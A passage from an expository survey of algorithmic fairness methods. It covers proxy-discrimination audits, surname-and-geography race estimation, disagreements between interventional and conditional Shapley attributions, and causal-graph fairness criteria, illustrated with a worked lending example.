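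Datta and colleagues chose to examine code after proving that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions that each seem reasonable: using the attribute itself counts as proxy use, replacing an input with an exact reconstruction of it makes no difference, adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference, and a model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute doesn't count as using a proxy. Examining code avoids the contradiction, but two programs that always make the same decisions can then get different results because their developers wrote them differently. A developer could exploit this to hide a proxy, and Datta and colleagues assume that developers cooperate. Their algorithm can also miss a proxy spread thinly over many separate expressions, and they expect deep learning models to need new techniques because of the models' size.

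A linear regression is a sum of weighted features, so its terms can be added in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore treat any sum of the terms, each included in full, in part or not at all, as a part of the model. One part might contain all of the income term and half of the postcode term. They measure a part's association by its squared correlation with the attribute, and its influence by its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. In the lending example, the district term has an association of 0.36, and its influence is 1 because it is the model's only term.

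There are infinitely many such parts, so Yeom and colleagues use optimisation to find the most influential one among those with at least a chosen association. The exact problem is hard to solve reliably because it is not convex, so a solution can be better than its neighbours without being the best overall. They also solve a convex version, which replaces a part's influence with an overestimate and takes less than a second to solve. If the overestimate is below the threshold, the model contains no proxy. Otherwise, the auditor has to check further, because the result may be a false alarm.

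They first applied this to a Chicago police list that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They had no access to the original model, so they fitted a linear approximation to the scores of 290,085 people. The approximation contained only weak proxies for race, which came in large part from a variable for gang membership. It explained about 80% of the variation in scores, so there could still be proxies in the part it didn't explain.

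They found much stronger proxies in their own model, which they trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities. The model used 90 census variables, none of which measured race directly. The attribute was the difference between a community's Black and White population shares, and the single variable most closely related to it had an association of 0.73. A weighted combination of 58 variables reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the variables one by one would have underestimated how much the model could reveal about race.

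The same model also contained a part with an influence of 14.5. This part varied far more than the model's output because the remaining terms cancelled most of it out. It is less clear that this should count as proxy use, because regressions often give large, opposing weights to overlapping features, so the part may be a by-product of the fitting method.

All of these methods look for parts or features that matter across a population. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) instead starts from a decision about one person. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. An explanation is suspect if it doesn't mention the sensitive attribute but every real person who matches it belongs to the same group. The decision is biased if every explanation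 for it is suspect or mentions the attribute.

One example uses a simplified version of the German credit data. A model classifies a man called Yahya as a good risk, and the explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new loan (a car) and his marital status (single). The explanation doesn't include gender, but it applies only to men because the data contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car.

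This definition is very strict. In the lending example, living in D would not be a suspect explanation for a refusal, because a fifth of the district's residents are from group A. Likewise, Yahya's explanation would no longer be suspect if there were even one single woman with a car loan. Sonna and Grastien treat the absence of such women as background knowledge about what is possible, but in a small dataset it may only reflect who happened to be included. They also conclude that Yahya's decision is fair because the model treats a comparable woman the same way, so on their account a decision can be both biased and fair. They offer the example as a proof of concept and have not yet tested the method on a large dataset.

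### When nobody has recorded the group

Auditors need to know which group people belong to, and often they don't. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages. Regulators and companies therefore estimate it from surname and address, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula. The probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

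P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all the groups. P(r | s) is the group's share of people with that surname, and P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in the area.

In the lending example, suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. For a resident of D with that surname, the formula gives a probability of belonging to B of 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. For someone with the same surname outside D, it gives 10%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would put the first person in B and the second in A only because of where they live. The formula also assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which isn't quite true, because relatives often live near each other.

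Mistakes in these labels can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. The blind lending model has a true gap of 0.066 between the groups' average predictions. If an auditor's labels are wrong for a random 20% of each group, each labelled group is a mixture of the two real ones, and the measured gap shrinks to 0.040. If the auditor instead labels everyone in D as B and everyone else as A, the labels are still right 80% of the time. But the measured gap grows to 0.110, because the mistakes now depend on district, which also determines the predictions.

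Xin and colleagues found both effects in North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. They matched 1.85 million voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code, and estimated race from first names, surnames and locations. Of the people they labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, but they labelled about a third of Black voters White.

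When voters were grouped by self-reported race, average premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. To isolate the effect of labelling errors mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average premium of their self-reported group and then compared the estimated groups. The gap fell to $1.71, but with the actual premiums, the estimated labels gave a gap of $3.42. Labelling errors were more common in zip codes where one race predominated, and they were still related to premiums after adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the estimated labels made the gap slightly too small. Since premiums in these data vary only with age, gender and zip code, errors linked to location may matter more here than in a market where insurers also use individual driving records to set premiums.

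The same problem affects tests of individual features. If estimated probabilities of belonging to a group average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for everyone else, a region where 95% of people are members will appear to be only 86% members. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to compensate. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature under test, so it fails for zip codes when the estimates come from addresses.

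Xin and colleagues conclude that auditors should use estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. One alternative they mention is to report the full range of disparities consistent with the available data instead of a single figure. Another is for a trusted third party to hold people's real group membership and run the audit without disclosing that information to the company.

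## Why do feature-attribution methods disagree about the sensitive attribute?

Feature-attribution methods divide a model's prediction for one person among the features, giving each a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. An auditor could use such a method to estimate how much an applicant's group contributed to a loan score. For the blind lending model, one version of a popular method gives zero and another gives a positive number. The versions disagree because they fill in the features left out of the calculation differently, and neither contains a mistake.

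### The Shapley value

The method uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. The calculation starts with no information about the applicant, when the best guess is the model's average prediction, and then reveals the features one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes. This change depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

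φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, the sum covers all n! orders, S is the set of features that come before feature i in each order, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. The contributions add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). A model needs a value for every input, so the auditor has to fill in the missing ones. The *interventional* version, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], draws them from the whole population, regardless of the known features' values. The *conditional* version, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws them only from people who share those values. Some papers call these the marginal and observational versions, respectively.

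The blind model predicts 0.18 for a member of group B who lives in district D. The average is 0.125, which leaves a difference of 0.055 to explain. The auditor includes group as a feature even though the model doesn't receive it.

| What the auditor knows | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| District only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Group only | 0.125 | 0.158 |
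| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The versions differ only when the auditor knows the group but not the district. The interventional version then draws a district from the whole population, half of whom live in D, so it returns the overall average. The conditional version draws from group B, 80% of whom live in D, so it returns 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.158.

With two features there are two orders. The interventional contributions are

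group: ½ [(0.125 − 0.125) + (0.18 − 0.18)] = 0

district: ½ [(0.18 − 0.125) + (0.18 − 0.125)] = 0.055

and the conditional ones are

group: ½ [(0.158 − 0.125) + (0.18 − 0.18)] = 0.0165

district: ½ [(0.18 − 0.125) + (0.18 − 0.158)] = 0.0385

The interventional version shows whether the model uses an input, and the conditional version shows whether the output varies with an attribute. The conditional version can give odd explanations for individuals. A neighbour from group A also gets a score of 0.18, but the conditional contributions are −0.0165 for the group and 0.0715 for the district. The model treats the two neighbours identically, but their explanations differ because of their group membership, which is not an input to the model.

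A contribution of zero doesn't prove that the output is independent of the attribute, even in the conditional version. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model's only input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the sensitive attribute is the square of that number. The attribute's contribution is zero in both versions because the average output is the same in each group, but the outputs are more spread out in one group than in the other. A lender using this model to refuse everyone whose input was above 1.5 would refuse half of one group and nobody in the other.

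### Which version is right?

The dispute began with SHAP, a widely used software package. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to calculate. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional expectations more closely. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP values should instead be defined with interventional expectations.

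One argument against the conditional version uses an example with two yes-or-no features that always match and a model that outputs the first. The conditional version gives half the credit to the second feature, which the model doesn't use. The argument is that an explanation should describe what the program does with its inputs. Changing one input to a program leaves the others unchanged, however closely the underlying facts are connected in real people. On this view, the missing inputs should therefore come from their usual distribution, and the auditor needs no theory of how the features affect one another.

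However, giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use may be an advantage for someone worried about redlining. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the disagreement over whether unused features should get credit the "indirect influence" debate. They point out that the conditional version of Shapley values fits the approach of Adler and colleagues, who count an attribute's influence through other features.

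Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, took a middle position, which is that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested this in two settings:

- **Loans.** They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. Predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. The test could hardly have come out otherwise, since in a model of this kind, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its interventional contribution.
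- **Genes.** They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40. But interventional rankings did about as well when the model itself spread weight across correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of six hours.

In a third example, Chen and colleagues used four features, none of them body mass index, to predict deaths among 25,535 people. The conditional version still gave body mass index a share of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features. They suggest that the same approach could reveal a model's reliance on a sensitive feature that its developers had excluded, but add that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, can also do this.

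Kumar and colleagues argue that conditional results depend on which features the auditor chooses to list. Suppose the lender's records also contain a postcode that matches the district exactly. If the auditor adds it to the list, the group's conditional contribution falls from 0.0165 to 0.011, and the district and the postcode get 0.022 each, even though the model and its predictions haven't changed. The auditor also has to estimate how all the features vary together. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, takes a shortcut by drawing its conditional estimates from the trees themselves, so it can't give credit to an attribute that the model doesn't receive.

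The interventional version, by contrast, tests the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. If a model uses income, debt and debt-to-income ratio, the calculation will pair one person's income and debt with another person's ratio. The model learned nothing about such records, but its output for them still affects the explanation.

Interventional explanations can differ between models that give every real person the same score. If all members of group B live in district D and nobody else does, a model that uses only the district and a model that uses only the group could make identical predictions for everyone. The interventional explanation would give the group zero credit in the first model and all of it in the second. Sonna and Grastien prove a related result for their logic-based definition of bias. Whenever a perfect proxy exists, one can construct two decision rules that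 agree on all real people, but only one of them changes its decision when the sensitive attribute alone changes.

**Causal versions.** Some researchers have tried to settle the disagreement by adding assumptions about what causes what. *Asymmetric* Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, use only the feature orders that fit those assumptions, for example by placing causes before their effects. In the lending example, if group membership affects where people live, the group has to come first. Its conditional contribution is then 0.033, twice the ordinary figure, and the district's is 0.022. The interventional contributions stay at zero for the group and 0.055 for the district. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary and asymmetric values coincide if the calculation treats features as independent.

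*Causal* Shapley values are based on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, not just in the model's input. In the lending example, they match the conditional figures if group membership affects where people live, and the interventional ones if the correlation has another source. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior causal knowledge a serious limitation of the asymmetric version. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the interventional and conditional versions because they are more practical than causal ones.

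Work from 2026 mostly attributes the old dispute to people confusing different questions. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) find that common methods and fairness criteria define an irrelevant feature differently. Under demographic parity, an attribute is irrelevant if the output is statistically independent of it, whereas under another criterion it is irrelevant if changing it alone doesn't change the output. The three argue that researchers shouldn't compare two methods' performance unless both use the same definition. They also warn that a feature that matters can have a Shapley value of zero, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel across the orders in which features are added, but they don't claim that this is common.

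Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies state their choices, including what it means for a feature to be absent. Studies that use methods other than Shapley values also need to state these choices. The paper cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

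This seems right, but the two versions are not equally useful for blind models. The interventional contribution of an attribute that the model doesn't receive is always zero, so an auditor learns nothing by calculating it. Only the conditional version can detect indirect dependence. But in the lending example it adds little to a comparison of averages, since the group's contribution is half the difference between group B's average prediction and the overall average.

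### When a developer wants the model to look innocent

Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others (2020) showing that a developer can build a model that illegally discriminates among real applicants but gets a reassuring explanation from a common interventional tool. This works because such tools rely partly on unrealistic records, and a model can behave differently on those than on real people's records. The problem also affects methods other than Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey report that manipulation can produce almost any explanation while barely changing the prediction.

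An explanation that gives the sensitive attribute no influence is therefore weak evidence if the developer had a reason to prepare for the test. Auditors should be especially careful with explanations that a company produced itself. They should also compare the model's decisions about real applicants from each group, because a misleading explanation does not change those decisions. If approval rates differ sharply even though the explanation gives the attribute no influence, the auditor still has to find out why. The cause may be a correlated feature rather than deception, since an unmanipulated interventional explanation of the blind lending model would also give the attribute no influence.

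### From one prediction to a gap between groups

Attributions can also divide a disparity among the features. The simplest way is to average each feature's contribution within each group and subtract one average from the other. In the lending example, the interventional version assigns the whole gap of 0.066 to the district, while the conditional version assigns 0.033 each to the district and group membership.

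In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) used a two-stage method that treats first the groups and then the features as players. They applied it to a model that predicts high earners in the Adult census data from age, education, weekly hours and marital status. They divided the model's true positive rate, the share of actual high earners it identifies, by 0.5, the rate for random guessing.

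In the first stage, men had a Shapley value of 1.047 and women 0.565, a gap of 0.482. These values correspond to the model identifying roughly 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women. With only two groups, the gap always equals the difference between their rates on the same scale, so the first stage adds no new information about its size. The second stage divides each group's value among the features, and the difference between men and women for each feature shows how much that feature widens or narrows the gap.

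| Feature | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 |
| Education | 0.181 | 0.114 | +0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |

Education's contribution was not statistically significant. Surprisingly, marital status narrowed the gap, because it helped the model identify high-earning women more than it helped identify high-earning men. In the same census data, Datta and colleagues had identified relationship status, a closely related feature, as an influential proxy for gender. So a feature can be a strong proxy and still reduce a particular disparity. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of features, while deleting the feature shows its effect in only one, so deleting marital status would not necessarily widen the gap by 0.296.

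The sizes of the contributions also depend on the rule for dividing credit among features. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value. Under one, Equal Surplus, age contributed 0.817 instead of 0.430. They then took a vote across the five rules on whether each feature contributes to unfairness. This is a reasonable check on whether a finding is robust, but it can't establish how large a contribution is. When they adjusted the model's decisions to equalise error rates, the gap fell to 0.047 and was no longer significant, and neither were the differences between the features' contributions.

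A gap can be zero because contributions cancel each other out. Mougan and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of explanations. They train a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict people's group from the Shapley values of the first model's features. If the inspector does better than chance, they conclude that the first model treats the groups unequally, even if its outputs have the same distribution in both groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis by one of the same researchers, repeats this claim.

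"Unequal treatment" is a strong term for what the inspector detects. Suppose one group tends to have higher incomes and larger debts, and the two differences cancel in a credit score. The inspector could tell the groups apart even though the model applies the same formula to everyone. The test is also a poor measure of how heavily a model relies on a proxy. For the blind lending model, an inspector that used interventional values would have an area under the curve of 0.80. That would not change if the coefficient on the district were 0.05 or 0.001, because any positive coefficient separates residents of D from everyone else equally well.

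### What neither version can separate

The conditional version splits the lending gap equally, with 0.033 for the district and 0.033 for the group. These figures are only coincidentally close to the gap's two sources, the district's own relation to default (0.030) and its use as a stand-in for the group (0.036). If the lender gave the district a coefficient of only 0.05, the gap would be 0.030 and none of it would come from standing in for the group. The conditional version would still split it equally, with 0.015 for each, while the interventional version would assign all of it to the district, as before. To separate the sources, an auditor needs the district's own coefficient, which requires a second model that includes the group.

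Attributions also don't show whether a feature's contribution is justified. In Tschantz's example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, the interventional version would attribute the prediction entirely to the test, while the conditional version would attribute part of it to race. The lending model produces the same pattern, even though the district, unlike the genetic test, gets part of its weight from being a proxy for a group.

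## What do causal graphs add, and what must they assume?

In the lending example, members of group B are more likely to live in district D, but the data do not show why. Landlords elsewhere may have turned them away, in which case belonging to B affects where people live. Or group and district may both depend on something else, such as where a person's family first settled. A causal graph is a diagram that shows which explanation someone is assuming. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, argue that judgements about discrimination need such assumptions because two processes that seem morally very different can produce identical data.

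### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The arrows never form a loop. From here on, assume that group membership affects where people live. The graph of the blind model is then

group → district → score

and the graph of what happens in the world is

group → district → default, plus a separate arrow group → default

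The separate arrow stands for the 0.10 difference in default that remains after accounting for district, whatever produces it.

Each variable with arrows leading into it has an equation that determines its value from its causes and random background factors. An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. This is different from selecting people who already have that value. Residents of D default at a rate of 0.18, partly because 80% of them belong to B. If someone moved the whole town into D, only half the residents would belong to B, and the default rate would be 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15.

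The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they had applied more often to departments with few places. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, drew two routes from sex to admission, one through the choice of department and one direct, and identified intentional discrimination with the direct route.

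### Splitting a gap into effects

Let Y(1) be the score a person would get if an intervention set their group to B, and Y(0) the score if it set their group to A. Let W be the *mediators*, the features that lie on a route from group to score, and let W(1) and W(0) be their values under the same two interventions. With E for the average over everyone, the effects are

total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

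direct effect = E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

spurious effect = observed gap − total effect

The direct effect is the change in score when the group changes from A to B but the mediators keep the values they would have in group A. The indirect effect is the change in score when the group stays A but the mediators take the values they would have in group B. The spurious effect comes from *confounders*, which are related to both group and score but are not results of group membership. "Spurious" is a technical term here, and the gap it describes is real.

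Zhang and Bareinboim published a decomposition of this kind in 2018, with slightly different formulas that average over the members of one group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the decomposition with scores that predict reoffending. Race may affect the score directly. It may also affect the score through a person's criminal record, if judges punish the same act more harshly for one race than another. Birthplace is a confounder in the paper's graph.

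Plečko and Bareinboim's *standard fairness model* sorts all the variables into four clusters: the sensitive attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. Its user doesn't have to say how the variables within a cluster affect one another. If no unmeasured factor influences more than one cluster, the effects can be calculated from ordinary data. With no confounders, the formula for the indirect effect is

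indirect effect = Σ E[Y | s = 0, W = w] × [P(w | s = 1) − P(w | s = 0)]

where the sum covers all values w of the mediators. For the blind model this is 0.18 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.07 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.066.

| Effect of belonging to B | On actual default | On the blind model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.100 | 0 |
| Indirect, through district | 0.030 | 0.066 |
| Total | 0.130 | 0.066 |

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total. Suppose all a model did was add 0.10 to the scores of people in B who lived in D. The total effect would be 0.08, because 80% of B live in D. The direct effect would be 0.02, because 20% of A live in D, and the indirect effect would be zero. The other 0.06 arises only when group and district change together.

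The table shows that the blind model's whole gap is an indirect effect. But the model's graph has only one arrow into the score, from district, and that arrow reflects both the district's own relation to default and its use as a stand-in for the group. Separating the two also requires the causal graph for default.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with features x and group a, and for any other group a′,

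P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every possible prediction y. Checking this takes three steps. The auditor uses the person's record to estimate their background factors, changes the group in the equations, and then recalculates every feature that depends on the group, followed by the prediction. A model automatically passes if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect.

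A model that never sees the protected attribute can fail this test when a model that uses it would pass. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices on car colour alone will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear and the insurer also includes race, the model can subtract the effect of race on car colour and use the remainder as a measure of aggression.

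The criterion can also forbid accurate predictions. If prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work, and unemployment leads to default, then group membership is a cause of default. A perfect forecast of who will default would therefore be counterfactually unfair.

In the lending example, a counterfactually fair rule that uses only group and district must give every applicant the same score. Suppose that members of A who live in D would live there whichever group they belonged to. For 80% of A to live in D if they belonged to B, rather than the current 20%, three quarters of those now outside D would have to live there. Counterfactual fairness requires their scores to stay the same, so the score inside D must equal the score outside it.

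This argument depends on an assumption about who would have lived where. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how similar they must be to the actual one.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

Kilbertus and colleagues let the modeller label variables that the sensitive attribute affects as *resolving* variables or *proxies*. A variable is resolving if the modeller accepts its dependence on the attribute as non-discriminatory, as many people would accept the choice of department at Berkeley. From their sceptical viewpoint, every route from attribute to prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while from their benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. "Proxy"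 here is a label that the modeller chooses, not a measure of how well a feature reveals the group or how much a model relies on it.

Under this causal definition, a model has no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy would not change the distribution of its predictions. Deleting the proxy from the model's inputs may not achieve this. Suppose the lender also records the length of an applicant's credit history, and that living in district D shortens it by an amount β because the district has few banks. A model that gives credit history a weight of λ then depends on the district even if the district is not an input. To cancel this influence, the model must include the district as an input with a weight of λβ.

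Whether the blind model is acceptable depends on how the lender labels the district. If the lender labels it resolving, the model has no unresolved discrimination and its gap of 0.066 is acceptable. If the lender labels it a proxy, the model may not use it at all. The data and the graph give no reason to prefer either label. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after the modeller has chosen the resolving variables, no test using only the observed attribute, features, outcomes and predictions can determine in general whether a model has unresolved discrimination.

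*Path-specific fairness* applies such judgements to whole routes instead of single variables. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* with a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. In their graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect how well prepared applicants are. Preparation affects test scores, but opportunities also affect them directly, for example through coaching. The college might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but reject the route from opportunities straight to the test.

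To check the forbidden route, an auditor changes the applicant's race and works out the opportunities that would follow. The auditor then recalculates the test score using the new opportunities but the original level of preparation, and the decision using the new score but the original race. The policy is fair if the average decision stays the same among applicants who share a chosen set of characteristics. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead corrects the variables on unfair routes before making the prediction.

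An allowed route may also need a limit on its effect. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) has the user list the routes that business necessity justifies and requires the effect along every other route to be zero. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) adds that an allowed route must have the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome. In the lending example, the route through the district contributes 0.030 to the gap in default but 0.066 to the gap in scores, so the blind model exceeds this limit by 0.036 even if the lender may use the district. A model that scored applicants at 0.10 outside D and 0.15 inside it would meet the limit and still be right on average.

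This test is stricter and more useful than asking whether the district is an acceptable feature. But to apply it, the lender must know applicants' groups and trust that the 0.05 coefficient measures an effect of the district.

### When the graph is incomplete or wrong

That coefficient may not measure the district's effect. If people with little wealth tend to live in D and also default more often, some of the 0.05 comes from wealth, and moving a person into D would raise their risk by less than 0.05. If nobody has recorded wealth, this error can't be detected from the data.

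Effects on individuals are harder to determine than averages, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out in a review of causal and other fairness measures. Even without confounding, the lending data do not show how many members of A now outside D would live there if they belonged to B. Of every 100 members of A, 20 live in D and 80 would live there if they belonged to B, but those 80 may include all, some or none of the present 20. So of the 80 people now outside D, between 60 and 80 (75% to 100%) would live there. The argument above that everyone must get the same score used the lower figure, but it works for any share below 100%.

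*Partial identification* means calculating a range of this kind instead of a single number. Rho and colleagues extend it to cases with unmeasured confounders. Their program searches for all graphs compatible with the data and discards those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly draws possible values of the hidden factors and calculates the resulting effect. The pooled results give an interval. If the whole interval lies above zero, an auditor can conclude that the effect is positive without knowing its size.

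They applied the method to COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal justice. Being African-American raised the score through the spurious route, while being older lowered it directly. The race result doesn't show that the score is fair. In their graph, the spurious route runs through birthplace, which they suggest may be connected to race because of past segregation.

Algorithms that search for causal graphs also tend to assume that effects along different paths do not exactly cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues note that exact cancellation arises naturally in designed predictors, and their own method for removing proxy discrimination relies on such cancellation.

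Changing the graph can reverse the conclusion. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect of gender on having a low income in the Adult census data. With education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, women were about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect. They then used a graph with relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was about 17 points, of which 97% was spurious, and they concluded there was no substantial discrimination.

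The second conclusion is hard to accept because relationship status includes the values "husband" and "wife", which depend on sex by definition, so it makes little sense to treat it as a variable separate from gender. Treating it as a mediator would reclassify much of the spurious effect as indirect. Holding it fixed also means comparing male husbands with women recorded as husbands, and the data contain hardly any such women.

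### Policies that everyone would want to change

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise another problem that remains even if the graph is correct. They consider stakeholders who all want a college's students to graduate but give different weights, zero or more, to racial diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every stakeholder prefers. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, policies that met any of several causal criteria, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, were dominated by policies that would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

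They prove that this holds for almost every distribution of applicants, meaning that any exception requires an exact numerical coincidence. The proof mainly assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and that applicants' value to the college varies continuously, without large numbers of ties. The theorem doesn't cover the lending example, which has too many ties because there are only two districts.

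However, the lending example does show the more extreme result that the paper proves for counterfactual fairness and some forms of path-specific fairness. In the paper's admissions example, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability, although the criterion rules out only one route by which race can affect admission. The reasoning is much the same. Any test score could have been any other had the applicant's race been different, so the college can't treat any two scores differently. If the college also recorded age, and race did not affect age, it could select applicants by age alone.

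This collapse has exceptions. If changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same number of points, the college could use a separate threshold for each group. Versions that compare applicants on fewer characteristics also avoid the collapse, although policies that satisfy them are usually still dominated.

The result is a strong argument against adopting these criteria to improve outcomes. It is weaker against the view that letting race affect a decision through a biased test is wrong in itself, because the theorem covers only stakeholders who care about who gets in and who graduates. The policies that do better also generally set different thresholds by race, which US colleges can no longer do openly. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather use causal reasoning to predict a policy's consequences and state openly that diversity is one of its aims.

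### Is race a separate cause?

Every calculation so far has changed a person's group while leaving the rest of the graph intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this makes no sense for race and sex. Causal graphs assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that someone could alter without affecting the others. Without modularity, we could not isolate a direct effect.

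Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce the objection with religion. A graph might have an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. But attending Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not a separate effect of it. Although an individual Catholic can stop attending, if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would mean something different and would probably have different effects. A modular graph implies that everything else about the category would stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call relations like the one between Catholicism and Mass *constitutive*, and compare them to the relation between a water molecule and its atoms. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that is no longer water, so it can't show how water behaves without that atom.

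In their view, sex as a social category is similar. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men. So it is a mistake to ask for the effect of sex "itself" after removing the effect of department choice.

They support this with an example in which an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, because earlobes have no wider social significance. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and treated as a type, rejecting them would be more serious. So the moral importance of the direct arrow depends on patterns that the graph treats as separate effects.

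For the lending example, this would mean that a direct effect of zero is little evidence that the model ignores group membership. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, argues that having a race means occupying a social position partly made up of certain statistical regularities, and that acting on those regularities is acting on race. If living in D is part of what it is to belong to B in this town, then the blind model does use group membership. That alone doesn't make the model wrong, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say we need a further moral theory to decide which uses are wrongful. Someone would also have to explain why the district is part of the category while, say, the length of a credit history is not.

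The objection is most convincing against hypotheticals that change a whole society, such as how admissions would look if men and women chose the same subjects. It is less convincing when the question is whether one decision-maker would have treated one person differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics can skip Mass, and similarly an individual member of B can live outside D.

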